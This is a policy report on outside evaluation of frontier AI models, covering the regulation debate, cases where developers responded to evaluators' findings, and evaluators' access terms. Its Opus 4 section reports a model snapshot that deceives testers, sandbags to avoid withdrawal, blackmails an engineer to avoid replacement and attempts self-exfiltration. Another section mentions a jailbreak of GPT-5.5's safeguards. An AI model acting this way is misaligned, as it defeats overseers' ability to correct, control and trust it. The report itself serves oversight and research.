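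Drug regulation is a grimmer precedent. Brundage and colleagues recount that the United States began requiring approval before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Proof that drugs worked became a requirement after the thalidomide disaster. Evaluators hope that a test result can prompt similar requirements for AI without such deaths. But Ngo expected tests of a model's ability to automate AI research to alarm only people who already believed in the danger. A reassuring result can also make legislators complacent about the next model.

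The campaigners' claim that no regulation exists is too sweeping, since the European Union's code of practice already calls for outside evaluation of the most serious risks. Their claim about lost talent is hard to check because it depends on what evaluators would otherwise have done. Their point about the burden of proof is the hardest to answer, but it is an objection to releasing models by default, and a government could reverse that default and keep the tests. Developers would then need better tests to prove their models safe. If the science is too young to show that any advanced model is safe, a strict version of this rule would block them all. The campaigners would welcome that result, but Amodei and most supporters of professional auditing want a system that safe models can pass.

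### Government as the reviewer

Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private organisations under public supervision. They think governments struggle to recruit specialists and keep up with new models, and that a government monopoly would concentrate too much power over AI. Khan (2026) disputes the practical objections in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, arguing that with only about five frontier developers to cover, a government could start sooner than a private industry built from nothing, and would be more independent. Governments also have classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, though agencies still lack workable arrangements for using them together in AI tests.

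The small number of developers also makes it harder to keep private auditors independent. Rules in other fields often treat a client that supplies 10 or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues admit that an auditor specialising in frontier AI may struggle to stay under that limit. A public agency avoids this problem, but the politicians it answers to may favour one company over another.

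A review's findings are not automatically binding because the government runs it. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a model, and the developer could launch if the centre missed a deadline. Khan observes that the rule would therefore bind only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to finish on time.

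In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected to an earlier plan for security agencies to review models without necessarily stopping any. Hatheway argued that a review with no consequence is not meaningful oversight, and that letting the companies help design it would compromise its independence. Such a review could still give a government time to protect its own networks before a launch, but it would do little for anyone the government could not warn or defend. Hatheway instead proposed a network of university and nonprofit institutes with their own computers and stable funding. These institutes would be more independent than today's evaluators, but they would rely mainly on publicity, as the advisory model does.

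### Four questions that divide these views

1. **Do findings without legal force change releases?** If developers regularly delay or alter models after unwelcome reports, advisers are already reducing risk and compulsion would add less. If developers usually carry on, the campaigners' first premise holds for most evaluation done today.

2. **Can an evaluator be independent of a developer that controls its access?** *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want to be let back in. A legal right of access might remove that fear, as might money from a common fund.

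3. **Are the tests reliable enough to stop a release?** Binding force raises the cost of mistakes in both directions. A false alarm would keep a useful model off the market, and a missed danger would go out with official approval.

4. **Does legal force survive pressure from those it binds?** Boeing's regulator handed much of its work to Boeing, and Credit Suisse's never used its strongest power. AI developers are rich, governments want their products, and few experts work for neither. Supporters of binding evaluation need some reason to expect that an AI regulator would hold out better.

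## What developers did with outside findings, 2025–2026

Several cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented publicly in enough detail to compare what outside evaluators found with what the developer did next. The findings had no legal force. The evaluator could not stop the developer in any of these cases, and where a release was at stake, it went ahead. The findings did affect other decisions, including how a developer trained a model, how it ran its own tests and what it wrote in its safety arguments. Some of those changes are much easier for an outsider to confirm than others.

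### Apollo's advice against deploying Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for deception and sabotage, in case its own assessment had blind spots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model reproduces Apollo's summary, in which Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

Apollo gave the snapshot instructions that invited strategic reasoning and tested whether it would deceive people in pursuit of its goal. It did so more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept up the deception when testers asked follow-up questions. In some runs it tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also deliberately underperform when it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.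 Apollo based its advice on how often the snapshot schemed. It thought the attempts would probably have failed in practice, did not consider the snapshot capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and found it weaker than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems.

Anthropic agreed with much of this. Its staff had seen similar behaviour, and it called the increase over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, "highly concerning". But it attributed most of the increase to a defect in the snapshot, which obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt far too readily. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a business gives a model before any user types anything. For example, early versions placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identities in a simulation when the system prompt cast them as a shopping assistant for illegal markets. In most of its tests, Apollo told the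 model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and it never used an ordinary prompt for a helpful and honest assistant, so the defect would have raised the rates it measured. Anthropic also said that artificial details, such as a company named SocialMedia Co., made it hard to judge the absolute level of risk.

While investigating the defect, Anthropic found it had accidentally left out of training the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset but did not think the omission was the whole cause, and it made several other training changes meant to keep the model's behaviour safe. The model then complied with harmful system prompts less often in Anthropic's own tests. In one test, the system prompt asked the model to run a medical advice app that sold sham products. Early snapshots almost always complied, while the final model did so at the much lower rate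 of earlier Claude models. To get seriously harmful behaviour from the final model, an attacker generally needed a harmful prompt and a long passage written as if by the model, and usually had to supply the passage again at every turn.

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's evaluations on the final model and relied on its automated behavioural audit, in which an AI agent plays a human and leads the model through simulated situations. The audit produced 414 transcripts of the final model, and staff spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts from several snapshots. Some scenarios resembled Apollo's, and Anthropic concluded from these that the model's behaviour was now "roughly in line with other deployed models".

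Other results in the system card fit that conclusion less well. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned from company emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the replacement shared its values according to the emails, and it resorted to blackmail more often than earlier models had. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic also acknowledged that the model would usually continue an attempt to copy itself out of the company's servers once it believed the attempt had begun. The company had started training against this very late, so the behaviour largely remained, though Anthropic thought its security would prevent any real escape. The repairs seem to have dealt with obedience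 to harmful prompts more thoroughly than with self-preservation.

Apollo advised against an early snapshot of the model and Anthropic released a different version, so calling the release an override would be an exaggeration. But Anthropic itself decided whether the advice still applied. Its reply to Apollo did not mention internal use, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff stopped using the early snapshot after the warning. Anthropic applied stricter protections to the released model than to its predecessor because it could not rule out that the model would help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, not in response to Apollo's advice.

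Apollo's effect is also unclear, because Anthropic's staff had noticed the same problems. Customers could try similar scenarios on the released model, but they could not measure the improvement because they had no access to the early snapshot. METR learned somewhat more that autumn, months after the model went on sale, when Anthropic let it speak to Apollo about the early tests and gave it evidence about some of the fixes.

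### GPT-5.5 and a repair the finder could not check

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the safeguards around it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes the results and OpenAI's release decision. The institute rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the general public, seemed slightly better at carrying out an attack. OpenAI decided to sell everyone a version of GPT-5.5 that would refuse dangerous hacking requests except from people OpenAI had vetted.

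This plan depended heavily on the safeguards. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a general way past the safeguards, in six hours. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers in its own campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. OpenAI released the model even though the institute had been unable to test whether the final version worked.

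Blocking every verified jailbreak shows only that the launch version of GPT-5.5 resisted attacks people had already found and confirmed. Another attempt by the institute would have shown how long a skilled team needed to find a new one. If it again took six hours, the repair would have added little protection. OpenAI also monitored requests and could ban accounts that raised too many alarms, so someone who got past the refusals might still have lost access before doing much harm. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the analysis in Transformer, accepted that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe but objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

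OpenAI had somewhat better evidence for its repair than Anthropic had for Opus 4, because outsiders took part in the final check. But OpenAI commissioned those outsiders and reported their result itself. The government institute that found the weakness had the expertise to look for another, but it could say only that it had not verified the repair, and OpenAI was not obliged to wait for it to do so.

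### gpt-oss and the value of a written reply

OpenAI faced a harder decision with its gpt-oss models in 2025, because it planned to publish their weights. A developer can adjust a hosted model's safeguards after launch, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI found that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach its High threshold in biology and chemistry, in hacking, or in AI research. To imitate an attacker, it then retrained that model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. METR and other outsiders reviewed its method.

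METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had decided in advance that each recommendation must concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, and must bear on catastrophic risk. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

OpenAI responded to the recommendations in an appendix to the models' system card, listing those it adopted and those it declined separately. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High capability threshold, and the company released the weights.

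The scope rules allowed METR to propose a better test only if it would fit into three weeks. Advice to hold the models back for three months while somebody built a better biology experiment would have been out of scope. The items OpenAI accepted therefore show that it was willing to improve the work within its own timetable, but not how it would treat a finding that threatened that timetable.

Of these cases, though, gpt-oss provides the best record of what a developer did with advice. METR published its own summary in October 2025, so readers can compare its account with OpenAI's. Anyone with enough money and skill can also download the weights, repeat the retraining and check OpenAI's conclusion, which is impossible with GPT-5.5 or Claude.

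### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Besides evaluating models, METR has reviewed the arguments that Anthropic builds from evaluation results. A developer can respond to an evaluation result by changing the model, or to criticism of its argument by changing the argument. METR published five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, according to its *Updates*.

The first concerned Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. Anthropic argued that the risk of either model acting on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Both models were already in public use, so the review could not affect their release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an exchange of about two months in which METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, sent the company written questions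 and spoke to staff.

One of METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic's argument relied partly on reading the model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. That evidence is weaker if training penalised the model for what it wrote there, because the model may have learned to hide such reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that it might not have been. The company later published information about the problem for three of its models. Outsiders could not have raised the problem from the public evidence.

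An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the published version listed 9 and 3. METR noted that a few of the remaining issues were new, so the difference is not an exact count of issues fixed. One remaining significant issue was that the model might conceal bad goals without ever putting them into words. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised its safety tests as tests, and it wanted a better account of how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. These issues did not change METR's view that the risk was low.

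METR had trouble checking some of what Anthropic told it. It planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers. By publication it had managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR also could not confirm Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication and changed nothing.

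In its second review, of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again saw passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misconduct was very low but not negligible, though it found the reasoning less convincing. It suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more.

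METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without weeks of public use that had produced no major incident. This is reasonable evidence for reviewing a model already on the market, but a reviewer with a veto over the launch would have had to decide without it. So METR's eventual agreement does not show that it would have approved the release in advance.

The third review, in May 2026, was the most critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer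 as a "no". More importantly, METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research well before it could do all of the work.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the February report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the launch, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR reviewed two versions of this report, as it had of the previous one, and advised readers to use its review of the original, which records the first version's faults. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make but repeated the main objection, that the conclusion was inadequately supported.

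In all three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticized how the company reached it. For Opus 4.6, some of the support for that conclusion came from evidence from after the release, so METR's agreement did not fully confirm the judgment Anthropic had made at the time.

### The acceleration assessment of November 2026

METR's most consequential disagreement with Anthropic was about the speed of AI research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for that speed. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company would reach it when AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. The research could continue past the threshold with these safeguards in place.

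In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production systems. But Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of the work. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of the report when Zvi Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but Anthropic had arranged for METR to examine the pace of its research.

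METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of what it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

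In conclusions published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval covers only statistical uncertainty about the index, while METR's wider range also allows for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

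Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's warning that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It said the estimate could also prove too low, since automating more of the research could speed up progress again. METR saw no obstacle likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the work, and it had little confidence in this view.

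The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

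Outsiders cannot reproduce the central result because the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Haiku 5.5's system card had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

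In the public version, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the roughly 100-page assessment in return for giving METR access. METR could disclose the redactions and which findings depended on the missing text, but it acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgment more than was ideal. In METR's earlier report on four developers, by contrast, no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where noted.

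Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive. He also argued that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his.

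The argument about a roadmap is serious. If a particular use of AI agents had doubled a company's research speed, competitors would copy it within weeks of reading about it. But the company would also have purely commercial reasons to hide the same text, and the public cannot tell which reason applied to which passage. Mowshowitz preferred a redacted assessment to none, but he wanted fewer redactions and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Confidential disclosure to a government would meet McCandlish's objection, because someone other than METR could check the evidence without showing it to competitors.

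METR published a separate review of the August risk report on the same day. After comparing the public and private versions with other internal data, it found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Redactions prevented METR from giving a more detailed estimate, so readers did not learn how large the understatement was.

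Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing colleagues' research, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold. The central estimates put it slightly below. If Anthropic's overall pace had doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of the threshold of two years' progress in one. METR's range extends well above and below that threshold.

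On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy covers expected as well as observed speed-ups, so the safeguards should follow in either case. The choice of reason matters more for the August report, because relying on expectations allowed Anthropic to accept the consequences of the threshold without conceding that its models had already reached it, or that its earlier assessment had been wrong.

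The timing suggests that METR's finding may have brought the announcement forward. But McCandlish had already promised a report on how well Anthropic was following its policy, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose such information. The public record doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

### The outcomes, and the cases nobody sees

OpenAI also widened its internal monitoring after outside testers reported in October 2026 that it had gaps. The table covers the better-documented cases.

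| Case | Outside finding | What the developer did | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo advised against deploying an early snapshot | Anthropic changed the training and released a later version, relying on its own audits | Apollo's advice and the released model's behaviour, but not the improvement over the snapshot |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | METR made 17 recommendations on OpenAI's tests | OpenAI adopted some, declined others with reasons, and released the weights | Most of it, since both sides published accounts and anyone can retrain the models |
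| Risk report on Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | METR agreed that risk was low but disputed parts of the argument | Anthropic corrected an answer about training and revised the report | METR's remaining objections, but not its private evidence |
| Risk report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | METR agreed that risk was very low but doubted the alignment assessment | Anthropic prepared a revised report; the model was already public | METR's separate reviews of the two versions |
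| Automated research, May 2026 | METR found the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion on other grounds | Anthropic planned revisions, which did not resolve the main objection | The objections and the miscounted survey answer |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | The UK institute found a general way past the safeguards in six hours | OpenAI reported a repair and released the model | That the institute found the weakness and could not verify the repair |
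| Pace of research, November 2026 | METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled and said the August report understated it | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, then declared its threshold met because of expected models | The estimate and its range, but little of the evidence behind them |

Five of these seven cases involve Anthropic and two involve OpenAI, but these counts do not show that either company ignores warnings more than its competitors do. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 is public because Anthropic published it. If a developer had received the same advice under a confidentiality agreement and said nothing, the case would not appear in the table. Companies that publish more therefore give critics more material. They may also be the companies most willing to act on findings, in which case the table makes the industry look more responsive than it is.

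Some successes are missing from the public record too. If an outside warning persuaded a developer to abandon a model, the developer would probably not publish a system card for it. Developers seldom announce release dates far in advance, so outsiders would not notice a two-week delay to fix a problem. The lack of a published case in which an outside finding stopped a release is therefore weak evidence that it has never happened.

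Differences in what evaluators publish also skew the sample. Most of the rows come from METR, which publishes a dated list of its reviews and negotiates the right to describe them, while none come from evaluators that report privately to the developer. The wider search by Stephen Casper and his colleagues found few specific public responses, which suggests that the detailed replies described here are unusual. A fairer count would require registering each finding when the evaluator delivers it, before anyone knows whether the developer will act on it or allow its publication.

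## What evaluators may see and publish, and who can cut them off

An evaluator's independence depends heavily on its contract with the developer. Under the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI made in late 2026, evaluators can reach unwelcome conclusions and publish most of them. The developers still choose the evaluators and the questions they may investigate, and OpenAI also limits which employees its evaluators may talk to.

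### The September pledges and the talks that followed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". The signatories agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR, but the accord gave no detail on how the reviews would work.

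Employee-like access still had no settled meaning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* takes it to mean the access given to staff who do similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. An evaluator with that access could check whether the company's monitors cover what its AI agents do and whether anyone follows up on the alarms, which someone who can only query a model cannot do. Amodei had a more specific purpose in mind, verifying that developers follow their own stated safety practices.

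The talks over publication were difficult. Reuters' sources said the companies feared that evaluators' staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees observe embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures could make evaluations worse. Company staff may speak less freely to evaluators in front of a colleague, and because few organisations can do this work, the bar on working at two companies might leave some developers without a good evaluator. Redaction is harder still, because trade secrets and evidence of risk are often the same information. For example, details of how a company trained a model would interest competitors and may also explain why the model misbehaves.

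Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on, one source said. Anthropic told Reuters that the report that it was seeking significant control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

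OpenAI had not always worked that way. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published a summary of their three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The two nonprofits could not independently disclose the redactions. The test took place in July and August, before the pledges, and the nonprofits said they expected more transparency in future. Unless readers know that text is missing, they have no reason to trust a report less because of it.

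### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters reported that the company was developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

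METR is in the top tier, but its six staff at Anthropic still may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* described the permitted redactions as limited and in areas such as these three.

Two of the exclusions, for privileged material and for model architecture, could matter more than they appear to. If a company has its lawyers lead the inquiry into an incident, much of the analysis may become privileged, although the underlying logs normally would not. A model's architecture helps determine whether it reasons in text that people can read, and developers rely on reading that text to catch misbehaviour.

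The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms meet the last of these requests, at least for redactions. The terms have been tested little so far. METR's assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research began in August, under an arrangement that let the company redact anything.

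SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights. There are sensible reasons to start a new evaluator on a small job, but the company under review will decide whether SecureBio's role expands. The approval requirement is also hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own principles, which deny developers any authority to redact results to hide an unfavourable finding. A developer could hide such a finding without redacting anything by declining to approve the report.

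METR's experience is evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep its access. Five months after METR criticised Anthropic's case on automated research, it had the deepest access Anthropic has announced for any evaluator. But METR has protection that a small firm on its first contract lacks. It is the best-known organisation in the field, and Anthropic would have attracted a lot of attention by dropping it in a year when politicians were watching.

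### OpenAI's four projects

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, the company said assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. The resources it listed included model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

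Apollo has the most detailed published terms. It will test whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz reproduces: training did not reward such subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, Mother Jones reported.

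METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. A second METR project, on monitoring, still depended on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Transluce has six weeks to examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they miss, and it cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought the Goodfire arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

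The rules on talking to staff drew the most criticism. OpenAI approves in advance the employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. In her view, evaluators need employees to tell them what they have missed.

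Even after an approved conversation, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence before it can publish what an employee said. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an employee may be repeating gossip or may have misunderstood another team's work. But OpenAI can also withhold documents that Apollo would need to confirm a claim. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, and OpenAI withholds the logs on security grounds. Apollo then needs OpenAI's attestation to publish the claim. If OpenAI refuses to attest to it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer said about the monitor.

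OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking its safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

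### How the terms compare with the pledges

| | September pledges | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Much like an employee's | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | Materials agreed for each project, without internal Slack |
| Conversations with staff | Part of Anthropic's plan | No detailed rules reported | For Apollo, approved staff, or others once OpenAI is involved |
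| Publication | "Without editorial control" (Amodei); "editorial independence" (OpenAI) | No approval needed | Apollo writes two reports; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | OpenAI's principles allow it for sensitive information | Narrow categories, which METR may question in public | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |
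| Duration | Ongoing, in Amodei's pledge | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Checking that the company follows its own safety rules | Amodei's stated purpose | METR may publish on the company's practices | Not the subject of any first-phase project |

Anthropic's terms for METR come close to what Amodei promised, while OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented its terms as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which are much weaker than that pledge. Mowshowitz thought the terms plausibly satisfied the accord and welcomed them as a voluntary first step.

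The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because Apollo published the restrictions it worked under in detail, while most of what the public knows about METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes from Anthropic's summary. Anthropic may have equally restrictive rules about interviews or supervision that haven't been published. It has also given its best terms to only one evaluator, and has described its other partnerships as early, with more limited access and publication rights.

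### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

Both companies pick their own evaluators. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported that in many cases OpenAI also gets to approve individual members of the research teams. Vetting is normal for people who will handle valuable secrets, but a developer that picks the organisation and approves its staff can avoid its toughest critics without interfering with a report.

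Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reported that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an evaluation contract if its relationship with Anthropic broke down. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report.

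In an open letter that September, a group of evaluators had set out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The evaluators also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that condition, and it is less clear whether Goodfire does. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but the price shows how large the commercial stakes can be.

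METR depends on donors, but it refuses fees from the leading developers and donations from their employees. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

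With that much money, METR can turn down work on bad terms, which a firm that depends on each new contract may be unable to do. But donors cannot give it access to unreleased models, so METR still needs the companies' goodwill. Donations can also introduce bias. Some of METR's funders support work on catastrophic risks from AI, and an evaluator that kept finding little danger might struggle to interest them.

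The voluntary standard AEF-1 deals with these conflicts mainly through disclosure. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it applies the standard. Its public reports state whether the developer paid, and it accepts no money that depends on the result. It accepts some payments from for-profit companies to cover its costs, but lets no developer control its research. It shows developers its reports in advance so that they can identify confidential information, and it tells readers whether redactions materially affect the conclusions. It reports which versions of a model it tested and says so if its access was inadequate.

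Disclosure lets readers make allowances for a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. An evaluator that a developer chose, paid and gave four days could comply by disclosing those facts. SecureBio has added protections of its own. It keeps one set of test questions entirely private so that it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on questions developers might have seen, and it publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that the developer's summary is not the only account.

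### What the Hugging Face investigators could see

The investigation at OpenAI in July and August 2026 is the best-documented example of how access terms affect findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what OpenAI's agents did and what the investigators could not examine. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt worked at Redwood.

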